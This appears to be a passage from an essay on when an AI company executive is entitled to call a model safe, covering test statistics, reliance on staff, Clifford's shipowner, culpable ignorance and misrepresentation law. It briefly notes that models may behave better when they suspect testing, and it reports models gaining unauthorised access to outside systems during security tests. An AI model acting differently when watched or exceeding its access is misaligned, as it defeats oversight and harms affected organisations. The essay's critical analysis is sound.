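Real tests are seldom independent. Testers often write one request and then vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 120 groups of 25 variants, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises to roughly 0.34%, or 3,400 failures in a million uses. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. Similarly, when an expert adapts each question to the model's last answer, a hundred such questions amount to one trial.

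The tests may also differ from real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 questions from ordinary users. Requests within the test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. This difference matters less for claims about catastrophes, because ordinary users aren't trying to cause one, and Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare. Testers who try hard to break a model may find failures more often than its users will. But if the model gives dangerous help only in a language that nobody tested, 3,000 refusals in English put no upper bound on its failure rate in that language.

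A clean result is also weak evidence if the testers would have missed the danger. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a model that is known to be dangerous. Suppose a team of attackers gets dangerous help from 90% of dangerous models and, because of scoring mistakes, seems to get it from 10% of safe ones. If the team reports no success, that result is nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If scoring mistakes instead produced apparent successes with 85% of safe models, the same result would be only one and a half times as likely with a safe model. A listener needs both rates to judge a clean result, so it isn't enough for a company to report only how often its attackers succeed against dangerous models.

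The calculation also assumes that the company decided in advance how many attempts to make. Suppose it instead repeats the 3,000 attempts until a round has no failures, and reports only that round. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 5% chance of passing each round, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 rounds.

But testers have good reasons to look at their results as they go, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that allows this. It explains the method with a gambler who, in a simple version, bets that failures are rarer than a given rate, winning a little after each trial without a failure and losing more after each failure. If failures are that common and the bets are fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, however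 long the game goes on. So if the stake does grow 20-fold, the testers can reject that rate, whenever they choose to stop.

Li and colleagues use this method to put an upper limit on the chance that the next trial will produce a new kind of failure. Companies can often fix or prepare for the failures they find, so the unfamiliar kinds are the main worry. A naturalist faces the same problem when estimating the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. The classic estimate, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 3,000 trials have produced six kinds of failure once each, there is about a 0.2% chance that the next trial will produce a new kind. So a company that has fixed all six still can't treat its record as clean. If the fixes changed the model, the company also needs to test the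 new version.

Finally, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Monitoring the model after release may not catch what the tests missed, because, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Taking the staff's word for it

The executive has probably not run any of these trials. Lackey argues that an expert's assertion can be improper, even if the expert knows that it is true, when that knowledge is second-hand and isolated. Knowledge is second-hand if it comes only from what someone told the expert, and isolated if the expert knows almost nothing else that bears on the question.

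*Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills, 2024) quotes Lackey's main example. Matilda is an experienced oncologist whose patient, Derek, has had a scan. The results arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before the appointment, Nancy tells Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. Lackey thinks Matilda knows this but is not in a position to assert it, because a patient's oncologist should be able to explain the diagnosis at least in part.

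Lackey's second example is closer to the executive's situation. A NASA manager called Smith is supposed to monitor the space shuttle programme but has neglected his work. On the morning of a congressional hearing into the *Challenger* disaster, a colleague tells him that a failed seal was the cause, and he repeats this to the committee. The claim is true and the colleague is reliable, but Lackey thinks the committee would rightly feel cheated if it learned how little evidence he had.

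Bird and Hills reply that science and medicine couldn't function if experts had to avoid such assertions. In one of their examples, a laboratory sends a blood specialist the underlying data only when a test is hard to interpret. Otherwise it sends just the result, and she tells the patient that he is anaemic. She could have analysed the data herself, but she would have wasted time and reached the same conclusion. Bird and Hills also point to Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, who announced many findings during the COVID-19 pandemic that other people had worked out. He received plenty of criticism, but not for announcing other people's findings.

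They add that Lackey's rule leads to absurd conversations. Matilda isn't an expert on Nancy's reliability, so the rule lets her pass on what the hospital administrator has told her about it. She can tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer and that whatever Nancy knows is true, but she can't tell him that he has cancer.

Bird and Hills think Smith did let the committee down, but for another reason. The committee had invited him, with plenty of notice, to use his expertise on this question. If he had fallen ill and an equally expert colleague had stepped in at the last minute to report his team's findings, the committee might have been disappointed but couldn't have complained of being cheated. They also suggest that the committee wants to know that it has received knowledge. Smith's qualifications are a reason to trust his engineering, but they don't show that he is a good judge of whom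 to believe.

Their argument is convincing as a defence of relying on colleagues. Lackey's rule would also apply oddly to companies. An executive trained as an engineer would need to understand the tests, while a former banker in the same job might not count as an expert and so could repeat whatever she had heard. It makes more sense to ask what the job requires than whether the executive is an expert.

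But Bird and Hills's argument is little help to an executive who has heard only that "the safety team signed off". In another of their examples, Fabiola, a physicist, announces a discovery after two teams have each done half the work. She hasn't checked either half, but she chose the people, and their leaders have told her how they verified a new experimental technique and had separate groups check the parts of a long proof. Unlike the executive, she would have a good answer if a reporter asked why anyone should believe the result. The executive at the press conference is answering the question that most of her audience came to ask, so by Bird and Hills's explanation people can expect her to have looked into it.

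How much an executive can rely on her safety team's word depends on what the team would have said about a dangerous model. Suppose the head of testing would approve 98% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones. If the model had a 50% chance of being safe beforehand, approval raises that to 95%. If the head of testing is afraid of delaying the launch and would approve half of the unsafe models as well as 98% of the safe ones, approval raises it only to 66%. The executive may hear the same words in both cases, but she can find out which one she is in by asking whether the team has ever rejected a model and what happened to the people who did.

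She may also have to tell the public that her evidence is second-hand. *Contextual expectations and norms of evidential disclosure in assertion* (2026) describes an experiment on when listeners expect this. Listeners expected the speaker to have direct evidence in some contexts but not in others. They expected the speaker to add a phrase such as "I'm told" when her evidence was less direct than the context had led them to assume, but not when it was more direct.

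Nobody assumes that the head of a large company tests its models personally, so the executive needn't mention that her staff did it. But people probably do assume that she has seen the results or had someone explain them to her. If her only evidence is a colleague's remark in the corridor, she should say "My head of testing tells me it's safe". Reporters would then also know whom to question next.

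### Speaking for the company

When an executive says "Our model is safe," the company may be asserting it too. In a 2018 paper on group assertion, Lackey argues that a group can assert something through its members' coordinated actions or through a spokesperson with the authority to speak for it. She regards the second way as more central. On her account, the group itself makes the assertion, and it can assert something that no individual asserts.

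A press officer who reads out "Our model is safe" shows why this is plausible. He may have no opinion about the model, and if the statement proves false, people will complain to the company rather than to him. An executive speaks for the company too, but she usually also presents herself as someone who has looked into the matter and is satisfied. When she does, she makes two assertions, one for the company and one for herself, and each needs its own grounds.

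In the earlier case of the report the executive has never heard of, the company may have good grounds for the statement while she has none. In other cases, she may have good grounds while the company has evidence against the statement.

Deciding what counts as a company's evidence is harder. If everything on its computers counted, a company would have evidence that no one had ever read. If only the chief executive's evidence counted, a company could improve its position by telling her less. A reasonable middle course is to count what the people responsible for the claim know and what they would find if they searched as carefully as the claim deserves. By this standard, a company needs to search its files more thoroughly before saying that a model can't cause a catastrophe than before saying that users like the new design.

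Such a search can be difficult even for a company that is trying to find the bad news. On July 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 records of the models' activity. In August its staff found a fourth incident, which nobody at the company had recognised before, in records that the company already held but the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

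### Results the executive has not seen

Suppose the executive has read and understood the report of the 3,000 refusals. She doesn't know that a second team made 1,000 attempts in less common languages and that the model gave dangerous help in four of them. She tells the press that the model is safe.

The second team's results are a defeater, meaning information that weakens the support her evidence would otherwise give. If the failure rate in those languages were only 0.1%, there would be about a 2% chance of four or more failures in 1,000 attempts. The best estimate is 0.4%, which would mean 4,000 failures in a million similar attempts. Combining the two sets of tests and reporting four failures in 4,000 would be misleading, because all the failures came from one kind of request.

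The company's assertion has poor grounds, since the people responsible for testing know of results that undermine it. The executive's own assertion may also have poor grounds, depending on why she hasn't seen those results.

Suppose first that the second team finished an hour before the press conference and couldn't reach her. She had good reason to believe she had seen everything important, so her position resembles case 3. She should correct the statement as soon as she hears about the results. If a manager hid the results from her, her grounds may be just as good, unless there were signs that something was wrong, such as a missing chapter in the report.

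Now suppose she told her staff a month ago that she didn't want to hear about any more problems before the launch. In a company where staff report problems freely, hearing of none is evidence that there are none. If there is a 10% chance that adverse results exist, and she would hear of them nine times out of ten, silence lowers that chance to about 1%. If she would hear of them only one time in five, silence lowers it only to about 8%. An executive who has discouraged bad news can't treat its absence as reassuring, and she can realise this without having seen the second team's results.

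Goldberg argues that evidence a person should have had can undermine her belief even if she never sees it. If he is right, the second team's results count directly against the executive. Philosophers who count only the evidence a person has can still find her grounds inadequate, because she knows what she told her staff. Whether she is to blame for her ignorance is a separate question.

### Questions to put to her

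Someone who has to judge the executive's claim, such as a reporter, a customer or a regulator, could ask her the following.

1. Which version of the model did you test, and have you changed it since?
2. How many independent attempts did you make, how many failed, and when did you decide how many to make?
3. Have you tried the same tests on a model that you know to be dangerous? Did they detect it?
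4. What will people do with the model that your testers didn't try?
5. How likely do you think it is that you are wrong, and who would be harmed if you were?
6. Who told you the results, and what reasons did they give you?
7. Which employees disagreed with the decision to call the model safe? May we speak to them?
8. Who looked for results that count against the claim, and which records did they leave out?
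9. What result would have stopped you from making this announcement?

She doesn't need to know every figure herself, but she should be able to name someone who does. A vague answer to the third question matters more than one to the second, because even many tests provide very little evidence of safety if they couldn't have found the danger. It's best to ask the last question before the results are in, because afterwards she can easily name a standard that the model happens to have met.

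The company may have good reasons to keep some answers private. For example, it shouldn't publish a request that got instructions for a weapon. It can show the details to an outside reviewer instead, but the public then needs to know what the reviewer was allowed to see. Some reviewers work only from a report the company wrote, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

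## Whether sincerity excuses an unfounded claim

An executive who can't answer those questions has probably broken a norm of assertion, but she may have an excuse and so deserve no blame. Even without one, she may deserve only a little blame.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, gives an example that separates wrongdoing from blame. Ed strays onto your land while walking through the woods. He has no right to be there, so he does wrong whether he knows it or not. If he watched for signs but missed them, he has an excuse. If the boundary was well marked and he paid no attention, he is to blame, though presumably less than someone who read the sign and climbed the fence.

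Ed could have looked up the boundary in the municipal records before he set out, but Rosen thinks he had no duty to. According to Rosen, however, an expert entrusted with a high-stakes decision may be at fault for not knowing something that was extremely difficult to find out. The head of an AI company who vouches for its model is closer to the expert than to Ed.

In case 2, the executive can't use the excuse that Williamson offers for false assertions, because her belief wasn't reasonable and her statement lacked even secondary propriety. She might still plead that she sincerely believed what she said and didn't know any better.

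### The shipowner

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship wasn't very well built and has often needed repairs. People have suggested that she may not be seaworthy, and the owner thinks that perhaps he ought to have her overhauled, at great expense. He talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes that she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

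Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. He thinks sincerity is no defence, because the owner's evidence didn't entitle him to his belief.

Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound after all and made this voyage and many others safely. He says this would reduce the owner's guilt "not one jot", because an action is right or wrong once it is done and accidental results can't change that. In his view, the owner would still be guilty but "not found out".

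The two versions match cases 2 and 1. The owner has the same evidence in both and treats it equally badly, so if guilt depends on how he came to his belief, he is equally guilty in both. But he can't be guilty of the passengers' deaths if nobody dies. I think the most defensible reading of Clifford is that the owner is equally at fault for risking their lives, but is responsible for deaths only if the ship sinks. Whether those deaths also make him guiltier is part of what philosophers call the problem of moral luck.

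The same goes for the executive. In case 2 she may owe her victims help and compensation that she owes nobody in case 1. But if reporters discover, after a year without accidents, that nobody had tested the model, they have as much reason to call her reckless as they would after a disaster.

### The belief, the act and the assurance

Someone might object that Clifford should blame the owner for what he did rather than what he believed, since he could have been certain that his ship was sound and still had it examined before trusting people's lives to it. Clifford agrees that a man who can't help what he believes can still choose what to do. But he thinks the belief is at fault too, because someone who already holds a strong belief, or wants to hold it, can't investigate as fairly as someone in doubt.

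That is a good reason to distrust the owner's inspection, but he could send a surveyor who doesn't care what the answer is. Likewise, an executive who is convinced on poor grounds that her model is safe can hire outside testers and promise in advance to publish what they find. If she does, her reasoning is still flawed, but it puts hardly anyone in danger.

Clifford would condemn an unfounded claim even if it were sincere. He thinks no belief is a private matter, because every careless one makes us more credulous and encourages other people to deceive us. He applies this even to a villager chatting in an alehouse, which seems excessive, but that does little to excuse the executive, because a great deal depends on what she believes.

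In Clifford's story, the owner wrongs his passengers by sending them to sea. He never says anything to them. The executive both releases the model and tells the public that it is safe, and she could do either without the other. Suppose she released it and said, "We haven't tested it for this." She would expose people to the same danger, but customers could decline to use it and a regulator could step in. Now suppose she assured everyone that it was safe, and a technical fault then stopped the release. Nobody would be hurt, but she would have invited people to rely on something she was not entitled to vouch for.

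In Clifford's second story, the wrong lies mostly in what people say. Some people on an island form a society to accuse the teachers of an unpopular religion of using unfair means on children, and even of stealing them from their families. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the accusers could easily have discovered this. Although the accusers believed everything they said, the islanders stop regarding them as honourable. Clifford thinks they would have been just as guilty if a closer investigation had proved them right.

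He also says we may believe what another person tells us only if we have reasonable grounds to suppose that the speaker is telling the truth as far as he knows it and that he knows the subject. The executive's sincerity gives her listeners grounds only for the first.

### James's reply

The American philosopher William James answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). James points out that we want to believe truths as well as avoid errors, and that we can't always do both. Someone who refuses to believe anything without sufficient evidence avoids some errors but misses some truths. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a single wound.

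James doesn't defend believing whatever one likes. He lets our hopes and feelings decide between two beliefs only when the evidence can't, and when the choice is also

- living, meaning that both beliefs seem real possibilities to us;
- forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing; and
- momentous, meaning that the stakes are high, the opportunity is unique and the decision can't be reversed later.

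James's main example is religious faith. The stakes are high when an executive decides that her model is safe, but her belief fails at least two of his conditions. Evidence can do a lot to settle the question, which is why companies run tests. And nothing forces her to choose, because she can say "We don't know yet." James himself recommends suspending judgment on most questions about nature, where the facts don't depend on us and there is seldom any hurry.

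She may reply that a competitor will take the market if she waits. That might force her to decide quickly whether to launch, but it doesn't force her to believe the model is safe, much less to announce that it is. Even Clifford thinks we must often act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief.

James also argues that some beliefs help to make themselves true. A few bandits can rob a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If the passengers trusted one another to resist together, they would, and nobody would try to rob trains. An executive's faith in her engineers might similarly help them to build a safer model. But it can't make a finished model safe, and it may do harm if it leads people to stop looking for flaws.

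The main limit on James's defence is that he claims a right to believe "at our own risk". A test pilot who trusts an unproven aircraft risks his own life. If he sells tickets, he also risks his passengers' lives, and James gives no reason to think the pilot's faith entitles him to do that.

### An earlier fault

Unlike Clifford's shipowner, who silenced his doubts, the executive who told her staff a month before the launch that she didn't want to hear about any more problems may have no doubts. When she calls the model safe, she doesn't know about the failures the second team found, but she is largely responsible for not knowing.

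The philosopher Holly Smith (1983) examines cases like this in *Culpable Ignorance*. An earlier "benighting" act leaves someone ignorant, and the ignorance later leads them to do something wrong without realising it. Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, gives the example of Anne, a lifeguard who slips out of her training for a cigarette, knowing she might miss something important, and misses the lesson on resuscitating infants. She later pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs the adult procedure, and the infant dies.

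Everyone agrees that Anne is to blame for skipping the lesson, but they disagree about whether she is also to blame for failing to save the infant. Some say she is fully to blame, because ignorance that is your own fault is no excuse. Others say it is a partial excuse or a full one. Those who fully excuse her argue that she was doing her best to save the infant, so her failure didn't come from any bad motive. Smith concluded in 1983 that full blame and partial excuse could be defended only by appealing to moral luck, and she now thinks no argument supports either position.

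Goodrich defends the partial excuse. On his account, doing wrong is enough to make someone blameworthy unless an excuse prevents it, much as striking a match lights it unless the match is damp. So he only has to show that Anne's excuse for what she did at the pool is a poor one, not that she had a bad motive. In judging her excuse, we can look beyond the moment at which she acted.

The executive has less of an excuse than Anne, whichever of them is right. Anne had to act at once with the skills she had. The executive doesn't know about the flaw, but she knows when she speaks that she told her staff to keep problems to themselves, and she is free to say that she hasn't seen all the results. Her ignorance may excuse her for not mentioning the flaw, but it doesn't excuse her for speaking as if she had looked for one.

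### Whether blame must begin with a knowing wrong

Rosen's later work and that of Michael Zimmerman would let many careless people off altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out their argument. Applied to an executive who doesn't realise that she is doing anything wrong when she calls her model safe, it runs roughly as follows:

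1. She is to blame for the claim only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. People can't decide at will what to believe. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from something else for which she is to blame, such as not ordering tests.
3. She is to blame for not ordering tests only if she knew at the time that this was wrong, or is to blame for not knowing it.
4. If she didn't know it, the same question arises about that ignorance, and so on back. Blame therefore has to start with something she did while knowing that she shouldn't.

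Clifford's shipowner may well meet this condition. He suspected that he ought to have the ship overhauled, and Clifford says that he worked himself into his belief "knowingly and willingly". The argument instead excuses an executive who is so impressed by her engineers that it never occurs to her to order tests.

James Montmarquet disputes the second step. He argues that people can control how carefully they form a belief, and so they control the belief too, just as someone who whistles carefully controls both the care and the whistling. Zimmerman replies that whistling is an action, while a belief is a state we end up in. The reply seems right, but it doesn't help the executive much, because ordering tests is also an action.

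FitzPatrick (2008) argues in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that a person can be culpable without ever having knowingly done wrong. He imagines that Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, sincerely thinks his treatment of poor families is acceptable. Potter has heard plenty of criticism but dismisses it without a thought, and he never does anything he believes to be wrong. FitzPatrick thinks such ignorance is culpable if Potter could reasonably have been expected to correct it, given his abilities and opportunities, and failed to do so through vices such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity.

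FitzPatrick's best evidence against Potter is that Potter, as a businessman, knows better than to rely on one group of analysts with a stake in the answer when he wants to know where interest rates are going, but doesn't apply this to his moral opinions. The executive presumably has outside auditors check her company's accounts, and she knows why investors wouldn't accept her word for the profits. She can reasonably be expected to see that the same applies to safety.

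Neil Levy objects that Potter doesn't regard his arrogance as a vice, so given his own beliefs he has no reason to change, and it isn't reasonable to expect him to. This might excuse someone who didn't suspect there was anything to check. But most executives would admit, if asked, that a model could pass a demonstration and still be dangerous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Guerrero holds that people can be to blame for doing something they admit might well be wrong, even if they don't think it is. That seems a reasonable standard for someone whose mistake could kill people.

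She might also plead that everyone in the industry did the same. Rosen has some sympathy for this kind of excuse. He describes an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is how things are done. Rosen thinks it would be unreasonable to blame him, since it would have taken rare insight to see past such a widespread assumption. But the executive could easily see that someone should test a dangerous product before vouching for it, since people have long expected such testing for drugs and bridges.

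### Two executives who were wrong

Suppose two executives, Nora and Helen, each announce that her model is safe. Both believe it, and both models have the same dangerous flaw. Nora hired independent testers, gave them the version she meant to release, read their report and asked what they hadn't tried. The testers missed the flaw, as any competent team would have. Helen watched some demonstrations and commissioned no tests.

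The views of blame disagree mainly about how much it matters why Helen ordered no tests. She may have thought she ought to order them but skipped them to keep the launch date, or the idea may never have occurred to her.

| View of blame | Nora | Helen, if she thought she should order tests | Helen, if it never crossed her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt depends on how you came by the belief | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
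| Blame must begin with a knowing wrong | Has an excuse | To blame | Has an excuse, unless some earlier knowing wrong explains her ignorance |
| Careless ignorance can be blameworthy in itself | Has an excuse | To blame | To blame, if she could reasonably have been expected to think of it |
| Ignorance fully excuses the later act, even if it is your own fault | Has an excuse | To blame for skipping the tests, but not for the claim | At most to blame for not ordering tests |

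The last row applies only if Helen doesn't realize, as she speaks, that she is doing anything wrong. If she realizes while speaking that nobody has tested the model, and she continues, she may be to blame for the claim as well.

Nora's excuse depends on how she chose and used her testers. If she picked a cheap team because it was known to be lenient, or would have made the same announcement whatever the report said, she hired them for show. She also needs to have sought as much evidence as such a serious claim requires. If she took the testing seriously and sought enough evidence, none of these views gives us a reason to blame her, though she was as wrong as Helen.

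The second row's verdict on Helen is hard to accept because it implies that the less an executive thinks about safety, the less we can blame her when people get hurt. FitzPatrick's view avoids this implication and can still excuse someone who couldn't have known better. The law has its own test of negligence, which needn't agree with any of these views.

### What sincerity still changes

Helen isn't a liar, but a third executive, Ruth, has read a report describing the flaw and tells the public that the model is safe anyway. Most people would blame Ruth more than Helen, and Miller (2018), in *Circumstantial ignorance and mitigated blameworthiness*, tries to explain why. Someone who knowingly goes ahead despite a danger shows a disregard for other people that someone unaware of it does not. Helen might have cancelled the launch if she had seen the report, but Ruth did see it and still didn't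 cancel.

This can hold even when the ignorance is the speaker's own fault. In an example Miller takes from Rosen, a man puts arsenic in your tea because he thinks it is sugar. Even if he should have checked, he is less to blame than a deliberate poisoner. According to Miller, how much less depends on what he foresaw when he failed to check. So if Helen skipped the tests expecting at worst some embarrassing mistakes, she is less to blame for a fatal failure than if she knew the tests were meant to catch fatal ones.

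On this account, Helen deserves the least blame if she foresaw nothing at all, which seems too generous. A company head who never wonders whether her product could kill anyone has neglected a basic part of her job, and the public can blame her for that even if she is less cruel than Ruth.

Sometimes sincerity doesn't reduce blame at all. Miller discusses the film *Memento*, whose hero, Leonard, can't form new memories. Angry with a man called Teddy, Leonard writes himself notes implying that Teddy murdered his wife, knowing that he will forget writing them and kill Teddy. When he kills Teddy, he sincerely believes that Teddy is the murderer. Miller thinks this belief doesn't make Leonard any less blameworthy, because when Leonard wrote the notes, he foresaw everything that would make the killing wrong.

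An executive could do something similar by telling her staff to keep the test results from her, so that she can truthfully say she knows of no problems. Thomas Aquinas called this affected ignorance, which FitzPatrick describes as choosing not to know in order to have an excuse. If she suspects the results show a deadly flaw, her honest answer to reporters is part of the plan, and she is hardly less to blame than Ruth. If she expects only complaints about spelling mistakes, she has still cheated her audience, but on Miller's account she is less to blame for deaths she never imagined.

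## What the law asks of honest but unfounded statements

An executive can deserve blame for an unfounded claim without having broken the law. Some legal rules excuse a false statement if the speaker honestly believed it. Others excuse it only if she also had reasonable grounds, and a few don't excuse it at all. Which rule applies depends on where she made the statement, who relied on it and who is suing.

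### Deceit

Honest belief protects a speaker most fully against a claim of deceit. In the leading case, the directors of a Plymouth tramway company issued a prospectus in February 1883 stating that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. But using steam also required the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which later allowed it on only part of the line. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors.

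The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their claim. The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889). Lord Herschell, who gave the main judgment, held that deceit requires fraud. A false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or is "careless whether it be true or false". By "careless" he meant indifferent, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't really believe it. The directors did believe their claim, because the Board had seen their plans and raised no objection, so they took its consent for granted. Herschell thought that someone who takes too little care in forming a belief may be blameworthy but isn't fraudulent.

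The executive in case 2 therefore commits no deceit, however poor her grounds, but those grounds are still evidence of whether she believed her claim. Herschell warned that a court needn't take a speaker's word for what she believed, and that if a claim had no reasonable foundation, she may never have believed it. He added that someone who shuts her eyes to the facts, or purposely avoids inquiring, is as fraudulent as a liar. An executive who tells her staff to keep the test results from her could therefore lose the defence of honest belief.

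Herschell also discussed an older case, *Haycraft v Creasy*, about whether a speaker must know what he asserts. A man had said "I can assure you of my own knowledge" that it was safe to give a certain Miss R. credit, which turned out to be false. Lord Kenyon thought this was fraud because the man claimed knowledge he didn't have. The other judges took his words as a strong expression of opinion, and he won because he believed it. Herschell himself thought listeners assume that a speaker at least believes what he says, even if they don't assume he knows it.

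*Derry v Peek* is still the main authority on deceit in English law, according to LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*. But Herschell reached his conclusion reluctantly. He thought people who invite the public to invest have a moral duty to take care that what they say is true, and he saw good reasons to make it a legal duty too. He left that to Parliament, which passed the Directors Liability Act the next year. The Act made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them.

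### Careless statements

A speaker is liable for negligent misrepresentation, even if she honestly believes what she says, when she doesn't take reasonable care to ensure that a statement is true and someone suffers a loss by relying on it. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, goes further. Its Civil Code treats it as deceit to assert an untrue fact without reasonable grounds for believing it, which is close to the rule that the House of Lords rejected.

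Under a rule of this kind, the executive could be liable in case 2 but not in case 3, where she took care. In case 1 she said nothing false, so there is no misrepresentation to sue over.

Whether a claim succeeds depends largely on who is suing. For financial losses, American courts usually allow claims only from the person or limited group the speaker meant to guide, so that one careless remark doesn't make her liable to everyone who hears of it. A hospital that asked the company whether the model was safe for its patients has a much better claim than someone who watched the press conference. For physical injury, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, extends liability to third parties if the speaker should have expected her false information to endanger them. Even then, someone must have relied on what she said, and that reliance must have caused the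 injury.

### Opinions in an offering document

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement describing its business. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if this document contains an untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would think important. They can also sue if it leaves out a material fact and so makes its other statements misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

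Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, stated in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The funds accepted that Omnicare had sincerely believed what it said. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether sincere belief was a complete defence.

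Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, imagined a chief executive who says that her company's TVs have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor launched a sharper TV last month, she has made an untrue statement of fact, even if she doesn't know about the launch. If she instead says she believes her company's TVs have the highest resolution, her statement is true as long as she believes it. It could still contain a false statement of fact if she gave a false reason, such as that the company uses a patented technology when it doesn't.

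A sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead by omission. Kagan argued that an investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have looked into the question rather than relied on "mere intuition, however sincere". The opinion could mislead if the company had consulted no lawyer, had ignored its lawyers' advice, or knew that the federal government disagreed. The company doesn't have to disclose every awkward fact, though. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, leaving out the doubts wouldn't make the opinion misleading.

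Suppose an AI company's registration statement contains the sentence "We believe our model is safe". On Kagan's approach, a court would ask:

1. Did the company really hold this opinion, and are the facts it gave in support of it true?
2. What would a reasonable investor infer about the testing behind the opinion?
3. What testing did the company do, and what did it know?
4. If the answers to the second and third questions conflict, does anything else in the document correct the investor's impression?

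In case 2 the company passes the first question. But an investor would probably expect safety tests, and the company has only demonstrations, so its opinion is misleading unless the document makes this clear. In case 3 the opinion rests on the testing an investor would expect. Case 1 is like case 2, except that the model is safe, so the investor may have lost nothing. In case 5 the opinion is insincere but correct, and the Court indicated that Section 11 wouldn't impose liability for such an opinion because it is unlikely to harm anyone.

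The US Department of Justice argued for a stricter rule, under which investors could sue over a sincere opinion if it lacked a reasonable basis. Under the Court's rule, a company may publish a poorly founded opinion if it discloses the basis or makes clear how tentative the opinion is. For example, a company would be allowed to say, "We believe our model is safe, but we've only seen demonstrations."

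Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the Court about untrue statements but not about omissions. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's judgment of how much investigation is enough. In his view, a speaker who honestly thinks she has done enough hasn't misled anyone, even if her belief is unreasonable. This would protect an executive who sincerely thought that demonstrations were adequate. Kagan replied that a company knows things about its business that investors can't find out, so investors have more reason to expect its opinions to have a proper basis. Her view seems better for safety claims, because under Scalia's the companies with the lowest standards could most easily call their models safe.

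Investors still find it hard to win such cases because they have to identify particular facts about what the company did or knew. They can't just allege that it had no reasonable grounds for its statement. The Court sent the pension funds' case back to the lower courts to consider, among other things, a lawyer's warning that one contract carried a "heightened risk".

### AI companies with shareholders

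These rules now matter to AI companies. Section 11 covers Anthropic's registration statement because the company went public on November 19, 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

If such a document states flatly that a model refused all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test when it didn't, the company is liable to investors who lost money, even if the mistake was honest. Directors have a defence if they reasonably believed the statement after a reasonable investigation. A careful director is therefore excused even though the statement was false, much as defenders of the truth norm say that a speaker can break the norm and have an excuse. The statement "Our model is safe" might not create any liability, because courts may treat it as puffery, meaning sales talk too vague for anyone to verify.

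Section 11 doesn't cover an executive's statements at a press conference. To sue over those, investors usually have to use the rules against securities fraud and show that she meant to deceive them or was reckless, so honest belief again protects her more, though not completely. According to a law firm's alert, *Second Circuit Paves the Way for Investors*, a federal appeals court has held that speakers whose opinions conflict with several other sources must "speak less confidently" or disclose the contrary evidence. The alert notes that many disputed statements come from scheduled calls with investors and analysts, where listeners assume that the speaker has prepared.

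All these rules compensate investors for money they lost on shares. Someone whom the model injured has to rely on other law.

### Evidence before advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. It set out this rule in a 1972 case about a sunburn remedy made by Pfizer, and explained it in a policy statement in the 1980s. An advertiser who says "tests prove it" must have the tests. For other claims, the amount of evidence required depends on

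- the type of claim and the type of product;
- the benefits if the claim is true and the consequences if it is false;
- the cost of getting the evidence; and
- how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable.

These factors resemble the considerations that determined when the hospital should rely on the executive's word.

The FTC's rule is the hardest for the executive in case 1. She had no reasonable basis when she spoke, so she broke the rule even though the model is safe, and tests she commissions afterwards don't change that. In case 3 she had a reasonable basis, but the FTC also acts against claims simply because they are false, and it doesn't have to prove that the advertiser knew they were false.

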